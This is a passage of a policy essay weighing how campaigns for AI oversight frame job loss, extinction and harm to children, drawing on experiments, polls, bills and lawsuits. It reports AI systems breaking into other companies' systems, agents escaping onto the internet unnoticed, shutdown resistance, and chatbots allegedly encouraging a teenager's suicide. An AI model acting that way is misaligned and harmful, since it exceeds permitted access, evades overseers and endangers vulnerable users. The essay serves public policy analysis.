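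Another pair of experiments is less encouraging. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, had about 1,200 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States read either that AI would replace workers or that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement trusted democracy less and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. The experiments compared bad news with good news, so the good news may explain part of the difference. The result still conflicts with Battiston and colleagues' finding that people who read the pessimistic statement were almost four points more willing to sign than those who read the optimistic one.

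The findings may differ because the pessimistic politician offered a remedy, while people who hear only that AI will take jobs may conclude that politics is useless. In AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo advises telling people that democratic choices can still shape what AI does. That seems sensible for any message about jobs, although the experiments did not test it.

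### Fear for oneself and fear for society

People are much more likely to see AI as a threat to overall employment than to their own job. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found that a majority of Americans and Germans saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. The gap was smaller in a 2026 poll of just over 2,500 working-class American voters for Working Families Power, a campaigning group. According to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, 73% worried about job losses in the country and 62% about effects on themselves or people close to them. Including people close to the respondents probably raised the second figure a lot.

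Concern for society, which political scientists call "sociotropic" concern, seems to explain the extra demand for intervention in the three-country experiment, because none of the statements changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. So a message can change people's politics without frightening them about their own prospects. But concern for others can lead people to support welfare rather than oversight.

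In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). They encouraged half to use ChatGPT and told the other half not to. Those who used it were no more afraid for their jobs. They liked AI better and were less inclined to support government limits on it, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues think these people expected to gain from AI while others lost out. All participants already had ChatGPT accounts, which made them early adopters in 2023. Such users are now common, and if the result still holds, the spread of AI at work could weaken support for restrictions while strengthening support for unemployment benefits.

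Fear for one's own job may build support for policies closer to oversight. In the unpublished *What If You See It?*, Anelli, Colantone and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution. An earlier experiment by Gallego and colleagues had a similar result. According to Haslberger and colleagues, information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensation.

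Golin and Rauh, by contrast, found that telling workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs did change how much taxation and how many government handouts they wanted. The change came mostly from workers who had underestimated their risk. The form of the message may explain the disagreement. Workers who watch a video see a machine that somebody could regulate, while those given a probability learn only that their income is in danger. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by giving both messages to workers in the same occupation.

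Workers in Golin and Rauh's study also said they were more likely to join a union, but no more likely to retrain or change occupation. People who respond by retraining, as participants in the American focus groups expected to, give a campaign sympathizers but no members. If learning about their own risk instead leads workers to join a union, the campaign gains an organization that will outlast the message. But these workers were only reporting intentions, as were the 43% of Battiston and colleagues' participants who said they would sign a petition.

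Messages about people's own work do not always raise support for regulation by much. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about technology's effects on either routine or white-collar jobs. They expected the news to raise support for regulation, especially among people whose kind of job it described, but the average effects were modest. Only those who knew more about technology reacted strongly to the material on AI.

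### Jobs lost to machines and jobs lost abroad

Early tests of whether automation could become a political issue, run before ChatGPT, were discouraging. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported three studies in which Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, told people how seriously automation threatened jobs. This did not change their opposition to immigration and trade. According to Haslberger and colleagues, people took in the facts about automation but still wanted the same policies. Few people at the time had seen a computer write competently, so the studies are better evidence of the limits of dry information than of opinion on today's AI.

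In a later experiment, *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) showed people in ten countries extracts from speeches by candidates who promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in what consumers buy. Some speeches attacked elites, some attacked elites and foreigners, and some did neither. Support for protecting workers was lower when technology was the threat. All the versions appealed to workers who felt vulnerable to technology, so a candidate could still win over that group. But a politician giving a speech about jobs would gain more from talking about offshoring.

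Leonardo Baccini and colleagues asked 3,500 Americans about a company laying off 1,000 people, and varied the cause. According to McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026), people expected politicians to act when the cause was automation or offshoring, but not in the same way when the cause was bankruptcy. Only offshoring increased their support for leaders willing to use force or ignore the rules.

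Blaming AI for job loss leaves no foreigner to blame, which has advantages for a coalition that needs both parties but may also motivate people less. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's experiment, and people get angry more easily with someone in particular. Campaigners on jobs could name the company that profits, as they already do with data centers, but none of these experiments compared a warning that named a company with one that did not.

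### The partisan gap

Republican workers are less worried than Democratic workers about losing their own jobs to AI. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked employed Americans whether they worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Half of Democrats were somewhat or very worried, as were 41% of independents and 32% of Republicans. Since just over half of Republicans in that survey wanted more regulation, many of them must have reasons other than their own job, and a campaign focused only on that risk will not reach them.

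*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and grouped them by how they expected AI to affect the whole economy. The largest group, 37.5%, expected companies to profit while AI replaced workers' skills, cut wages and hiring, and left consumers with worse products at higher prices. Another 33.5% thought AI would mostly make workers better at their jobs. In the United States, the pessimists were more likely than the optimists to have voted for Trump in 2020, while in Canada they were more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democrats.

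In 2023, Republicans were more likely to believe that AI replaces workers, while in 2026, Democrats were more likely to fear for their own jobs. Both could be true at once, since Democrats more often have the office jobs that language models can do. Or opinion may have shifted after a Republican president embraced the industry. The questions and dates differ too much to tell which explanation is right. If the wording explains the difference, "American workers" is a better phrase than "your job" for reaching Republicans, which would be easy to test.

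The pessimists in Borwein and colleagues' study were more likely to favor taxing and regulating AI, but also more likely to favor cutting immigration, especially of low-skilled workers. These are correlations, and regulation of AI was among the two most popular kinds of policy in every group. Still, a campaign on jobs will attract some people whose preferred remedy is cutting immigration, which would drive away other members of the coalition.

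### What employers and economists reply

Employers and many economists respond to warnings of job loss by arguing that new machines have always destroyed some jobs but created more and better ones over time. They consider predictions of lasting unemployment an old mistake, which economists call the Luddite fallacy after the textile workers who broke machines. They believe the government should help people move to new work, and that holding back the technology would only make everyone poorer.

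The evidence so far gives some support to people who doubt that AI is causing widespread job loss. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark. In the United States, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that workers, on average, put the odds that generative AI will cost them their job in the next two years at one in five. That is close to how often people actually lose a job for any reason over a similar period. The study mostly did not find the expected damage in the occupations most exposed to AI, with some exceptions among young workers.

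Those exceptions matter to campaigners because a national average can stay flat while people leaving college struggle to get a first job. Both studies also cover models weaker than the ones employers can now buy, so neither can rule out large losses in the future. But the studies don't support the claim that AI is *already* destroying jobs across the economy, and opponents of a campaign that makes it will point that out.

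The reply would partly work on the public. Arntz and colleagues found that giving people scientific information about automation and work reduced their concern. Magistro, Borwein and Lee-Whiting found in four English-speaking countries that telling people about automation's costs and benefits changed their judgments of whether a firm had acted fairly more than it changed the policies they wanted. The optimistic statement in the three-country experiment, which is close to what an employers' federation might say, lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points.

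The balanced statement is the nearest thing in that experiment to hearing both sides, and its results are the ones I would expect a real campaign to resemble. Demand for intervention still rose by four points, so the reassuring half did not cancel the warning. Willingness to sign fell by 3.5. If a public argument works the same way, opponents do not have to persuade people that their jobs are safe. Making the question look complicated would be enough to keep many of them at home. (A real debate has two speakers who contradict each other, which may feel quite different from one politician being judicious.)

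*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives an economic argument for taxing automation that does not depend on AI being dangerous. When a company replaces workers, those workers have less to spend, and every company that sells to them loses some business. Call the lost demand from automating one task ℓ and the number of companies N. The company that automates bears only ℓ/N of the loss, so it automates more than would be best even for the companies as a group. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task would make the company pay for the rest. With ten companies and $100 of lost demand, the company bears $10 itself and pays $90 in tax. To collect the tax, the government would need to know how much each company automates, which is hard to observe, but nobody would need to test a frontier model.

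### Where the worry goes

Legislators concerned about AI and work mostly talk about adopting AI faster. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analyzed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the responses proposed by speakers on AI and work, 55.2% were for investment and adoption, 21.8% for regulation or restriction, 20.6% for training, and 2.3% for compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income.

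For now, investment and training are much more likely than redistribution to crowd out oversight under the job-loss frame. The regulation figure is also too high as a measure of oversight, since it includes robot taxes and limits on monitoring workers, which are not checks on frontier developers. The radical left argued most clearly for restriction. Radical-right parties sided with the supporters of adoption, even though workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for them.

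American proposals show the same drift. In the Working Families Power poll, 84% supported free training for displaced workers and 79% supported making companies share productivity gains with their staff. ARI (2025), an AI policy group, recommended four approaches to job losses: retraining, better unemployment insurance, vocational schooling and tax-advantaged savings accounts for education. These could help workers but would require nothing of AI developers. The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is an exception. It would turn worry about jobs into a limit on development by stopping data center construction until the country has safeguards for workers, consumers and communities.

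Job loss could be a lasting grievance because money might not make up for it. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he also works. Most workers would leave their job if they were guaranteed their current salary. But a fifth would stay even if they were guaranteed 120% of it for leaving, and a third valued their work mainly for its own sake. These workers would have a reason to stay in a coalition after the government offered compensation, though the majority might well accept the offer.

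I think the case for leading with jobs is good for a campaign about how employers use AI, because the audience is large, the remedy is obvious, and unions already have the members. The case is much weaker for a campaign about testing frontier models, because a truck driver can reasonably ask how a safety test would keep him employed. Either campaign would be easier to defend if it talked about pay, monitoring and who makes decisions at work instead of forecasting mass unemployment. Workers can already check whether software is setting their shifts, and a study of national employment wouldn't refute what they find.

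## Extinction and loss of control

Warnings about extinction support oversight laws more directly than warnings about job losses do. Someone who believes that an AI system could escape its makers' control has an obvious reason to want outside tests, a way to shut systems down, or a halt to development. Critics mostly question how the public responds to the warning. They say that ordinary people don't believe it, that those who do don't act, and that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

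### Why people might reject the warning

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case against leading with extinction. They tested the ranking on AI but took their explanations for it from research on other subjects.

According to terror management theory, people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and existing worldview, often by dismissing whatever reminded them. Even well-educated people underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself faster and faster may feel unrealistic to them. People also remember information better when they can connect it with their own lives (the self-reference effect).

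All of this could apply to AI, but the self-reference effect is a finding about memory, not about political action such as signing a petition or phoning a senator. Nuclear war also complicates the theory. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, changed opinion and policy, though no viewer had experienced a full nuclear war. They answer that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, extinction warnings are held back by the lack of a precedent, which events can supply.

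Americans have also given their own reasons for rejecting the warning. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The research group then surveyed a new sample, in which 31% disagreed, and sorted their reasons by theme.

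Among those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, and many of them named climate change. Another 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. About 9% said people would always control AI, and a similar share cited AI's benefits. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

About half of those who disagreed said that AI mattered less than other problems, that it was not urgent, or both, twice as many as flatly denied the danger. The wording probably encouraged this, because the statement put AI beside nuclear war and people could reply that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Someone who writes that may still want AI companies to face outside tests. These answers can't be used to test terror management theory, since people who avoid thinking about death are unlikely to write that they do.

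### Frightening and hopeful versions

An experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation tested whether the tone of a warning matters. It assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles explaining how future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. One article focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from danger to hope.

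The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. In the control group, 2% gave existential risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 9% of those who read that article. This seems inconsistent with the idea that most people shut out reminders of death, although readers found the article less credible.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with no significant difference between them. Support for the agency was higher among people who were more afraid, but also among people who believed more strongly that regulation would work, and the hopeful article did more to strengthen that belief. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in development the most. The frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would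 read about the subject or discuss it.

So a campaign for a regulator may need to put as much effort into showing that regulation can work as into describing the danger. Granulo gave similar advice about jobs. But the experiment used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles may explain the results, and the student who ran it warned that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

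*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examines whether people's views changed after they heard the argument at length. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he cowrote. He then answered counterarguments from Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for another 35 minutes and took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after the event.

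Participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. They were choosing among seven wide ranges, so the median moved up by only one range. The average estimate rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants gave the same answer both times.

The study had no control group, so the change could have other causes. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction, compared with 70% of voters in a national poll from July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

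Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. These groups are tiny, but the pattern is consistent with the Oxford result that people take in the argument when they meet it. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether audience members intended to act, and did not survey them again later.

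### The distraction argument

Many critics would object to the extinction frame even if it persuaded everyone. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, though it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Some critics add that talk of all-powerful machines helps AI companies by making their products sound impressive to investors.

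*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 on 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, with a few opening lines each, about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

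The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The results for present harms were less tidy:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction for many tests? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
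| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only the drop in expected impact in the second experiment supports the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi measured impact again in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, and the drop did not recur. Their p-value for that result (0.45) implies that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. People in every group, including those who had just read about extinction, also considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

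This is good evidence that frightening stories don't use up a reader's capacity to worry. But participants saw five headlines once, while a real campaign lasts for months, and the experiments could not show whether warnings about extinction use up anything else, such as time or money. A legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. A foundation that gives a million dollars to research on runaway AI can't give the same million to research on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also separates worry from these other resources, and lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

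People who defend the extinction frame have two main replies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument premise by premise. To show that talk of extinction distracts by increasing investment, for instance, critics would have to show that the talk caused the investment and that the investment took attention from present harms. The success of ChatGPT more simply explains the investment, and it may explain the talk as well. *Big bang, low bar* relies on a risk-management rule that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. The rule works against critics who call extinction speculative, but it is less useful against those who say that a committee has time for only one bill this year.

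Someone could test the institutional version of the argument by counting hearings, grants and enforcement staff before and after extinction entered the debate. Sanders's record points against it, since he sponsored both the bill to stop data centers until workers have safeguards and a bill to ban superintelligence. But he is only one senator, and unusually active on this subject.

### What changed in 2026

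Both rankings that put extinction last came before the summer of 2026, when real incidents began to support fears of losing control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that their AI had broken into other companies' systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, also describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet on their own and sent one another tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. By early October, the person who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports had also left.

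Polls from that September found widespread fear. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) both appeared in the middle of the month. Landymore covers a Politico poll, which is probably the one Common Dreams reported. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In March, by comparison, YouGov had found 41% concerned that a technology of any kind would end the human race.

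These figures suggest a rise but don't show how large it is, because the pollsters asked different questions. Quinnipiac's question is especially easy to agree with, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it improbable. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a question that is harder to agree with, asked of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. In that poll, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

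Where pollsters did repeat a question, the results are mixed. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the incidents, the figure was 53%, so the summer's news did not make people more pessimistic about AI in general.

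It may have divided them, however. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. In 2023 this fear was one of the few that liberals and conservatives shared equally, which made it attractive for a coalition that needs both, but it has lost that advantage, at least for now. Conservatives may have heard less about the incidents. Those in the Engagious groups came to find catastrophe plausible once someone told them about an incident.

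Even voters who fear AI rarely treat it as a priority. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Another 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and about 2% both thought extinction likely and named it. Expecting extinction therefore made little difference, since about one in 14 of the voters who expected it made AI a top issue, against about one in 18 of everyone else. Rounding makes these fractions uncertain, but not by enough to hide a large gap. The poll preceded the worst of the incidents, and Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks opinion could move suddenly, as it did when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* and voters reacted more strongly than earlier polls had suggested.

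Extinction came last among the 18 American messages tested in October 2025. It would probably score higher now, mostly among liberals, but still below jobs, though this is a guess until somebody repeats the test. The incidents are evidence against the claims that AI is not a threat yet or will always stay under human control, but they don't bear on the more common objection that other problems matter more. Quinnipiac also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own, so a message about catastrophe in general may do better than one about machines escaping control.

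### Persuading legislators

A campaign needs to persuade fewer people if it lobbies legislators directly, as ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, has done with the extinction frame. Its staff briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed its statement. In it, they cite the scientists and executives who warned of extinction, say that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

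A briefing avoids several of the obstacles that Trippenbach and colleagues describe. A legislator has time to ask why nobody could just switch the machine off, and preparing for unlikely disasters is part of the job. The Harvard event was closer to a briefing than to a leaflet, and the newcomers were the ones who changed their minds. ControlAI also asked its audience to do something specific that they could do immediately, and most extinction messages to the public don't include such a request.

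The number of supporters is a weaker result than it looks, because a backbencher risks almost nothing by adding a name to a statement, and those who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic. By the end of 2025, the government had still not introduced a bill. If Culpepper's argument about quiet politics holds, that may continue while voters ignore the subject, because companies can brief the same legislators more often and with more staff. ControlAI's approach can probably get an issue onto the agenda more cheaply than a mass campaign, but supporters in Parliament will find it hard to push a reluctant government if few of their constituents raise the subject.

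### The bill to ban superintelligence

In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have taken the extinction frame to its furthest conclusion. On September 3, 2026, they announced a proposal to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that lawmakers unveiled the legislation on September 23. The bill has not become law.

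*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The act would ban the development and deployment of both kinds. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown. Individuals who broke the ban could spend 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

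The ban's definition is the easiest part to attack. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the ban would criminalize AI that people already use. That is a plausible reading, since the sponsors' summary doesn't specify whether a system must match an average person or an expert, or how many tasks make a broad range. Congress could add thresholds. The other half of the definition, which covers systems that could disempower humanity, is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can easily tell whether a system meets it without building and testing that system. A ban would therefore need much of the testing that milder bills propose.

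Opponents can also object that the pause has no fixed end. It would last until the agency was working, which would require money from Congress and a president willing to staff it. Supporters might see the open end as an advantage, because it would give AI companies a reason to want a regulator quickly. China is a further difficulty, because although the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, American companies would have to stop before any other country agreed to.

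Public support for a halt depends heavily on which alternatives a survey offers. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A pause therefore has the support of a sizeable minority, and many other worried people might prefer a testing law.

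The sponsors' language may make it harder to win Republicans. Their announcement is as much about "AI oligarchs" as about runaway machines, which could attract people on the left who care more about corporate power than about extinction. But the bill was introduced as concern about extinction was becoming a liberal cause, and it lacks the mix of left and right that signed the 2025 Superintelligence Statement. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, has used similar warnings to call for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, so the same fear can support a more modest bill. In November, Casar himself called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would spare products already on sale, but inspectors would need to see how companies do their research.

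## Harm to children

The bill to ban superintelligence has not passed, but California enacted two laws on chatbots and children within a year, the second with no votes against it in the state Senate. The second law requires independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments before release, all of which AI safety groups also want for frontier models. However, it applies to companion chatbots and may not make frontier oversight any more likely.

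### From two deaths to new laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. The companies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case proceed. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle it and several similar suits, so the case did not resolve the constitutional question.

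Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI replied in court that he had been at risk for years beforehand and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. By October 2026, the company faced dozens of private suits.

California acted first, in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243. The law requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to keep procedures for detecting talk of self-harm. It passed with votes from both parties and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from ‘unregulated’ AI chatbots*. But Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill sponsored by Common Sense Media. It would have kept companies from offering companion chatbots to minors until the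 products met basic safety requirements, and Newsom feared it would amount to a ban.

The next bill, SB 1119, combined parts of both. Lawmakers called it Adam's Law and passed it on August 31, 2026, by 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on September 10. Companies must set time limits and turn off notifications for minors unless a parent changes the settings, and they must notify a parent of a credible threat of imminent self-harm. They are also liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs, including romantic roleplay and flattery that encourages dependence.

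Congress has moved more slowly. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors and require them to verify users' ages. In June 2026, Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced a bill on children's safety and privacy (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). In July, Democrat Andy Kim and Republican Jon Husted introduced a bill to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic conversations with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). By August 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills, nor any other on children and chatbots.

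State attorneys general have sued OpenAI without waiting for new laws. Florida sued in June 2026, and on October 14 Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI broke existing consumer protection laws (AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026)), and they want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026)). The cases are at an early stage. OpenAI says that its protections for young users lead the industry and that states should write rules for every AI company instead of singling out one.

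### Why both parties act

Bereaved parents are unusually effective campaigners. In September 2025, Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley, who introduced the GUARD Act six weeks later. In Colorado, Cynthia Montoya has spoken publicly about her daughter Juliana, who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. A senator can more easily dismiss a forecast of extinction as speculation than a parent's account of a child's death. In the experiment on vivid stories, one identifiable victim also raised concern more than statistics did.

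The two parties can also support the same restriction for different reasons. When Adam's Law passed, State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat, accused Washington of catering to "tech oligarchs". Iowa's Republican attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI was hurting children and "lying to Iowans". Neither had to accept the other's view of big business or government, because nearly everyone already thinks the law should protect children from dangerous products.

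Both parties had experience addressing social media's harm to children before they turned to AI. Attorneys general are now using an approach against OpenAI that has won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Legislators already had draft bills on age checks and addictive design, and parents' groups had learned to lobby.

But the suits against OpenAI have less bipartisan support than the case against Meta. Of the eight states that sued in October, only Arizona has a Democratic attorney general, whereas 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. For now, the frame attracts both parties, but they don't always support the same campaign. Democrats may prefer to legislate, as they did in California, or may join the suits later.

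Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of creating hacking agents as well as hurting children and deceiving adults. So at least some officials see chatbot deaths and the summer's security incidents as signs of the same recklessness. Hawley and Blumenthal have likewise sponsored both the GUARD Act and a bill to test frontier models.

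Members of Congress agree that children need protection, but they have not agreed on how strict a federal law should be. In late June 2026, the House passed by a wide margin a package on children's online safety that PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes as a compromise. Several senators called it "toothless", and in August a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own, covering addictive design and chatbots (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). One was the Kids Online Safety Act, which the committee backed unanimously, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The full Senate had passed an earlier version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not pass it.

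### What the tests can show

Harm to children came second to jobs in the American ranking, but a ranking can't show how much a warning about children adds to support for a law, let alone for testing frontier models. A survey experiment could measure this by showing some respondents an account of a death linked to a chatbot, then asking all of them about age limits, audits and frontier testing. Support for age limits is probably already too high for the account to raise it much, so the answers about frontier testing would be more informative.

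Polls can at least show who cares most. In the British survey behind the *UK Compass*, conducted in December 2025, people chose between safety and opportunity on six issues. They preferred safety by at least three to one on four of them, including child safety. Child safety also had the widest gender gap of the 14 risks in the survey, with concern 14 points higher among women than among men. Women were three times as likely as men to be undecided about their vote, so a party might gain from the issue. But people tended to rate threats to children's safety as frightening rather than likely, whereas they both feared and expected the loss of privacy and of low-paid jobs.

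The legislative record is stronger evidence than these polls, but it does not separate the effect of the child-harm framing from other causes either. California's Democrats hold large majorities and had regulated technology companies for years before any chatbot-related death. Adam's Law also had the support of the best-known company it regulates, which partly explains the lopsided vote.

### The ballot measure that divided the movement

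OpenAI supported Adam's Law after a dispute that split the child-safety groups. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 (KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*). Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" (*Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, 2025), then proposed a ballot measure so that voters could overrule the governor.

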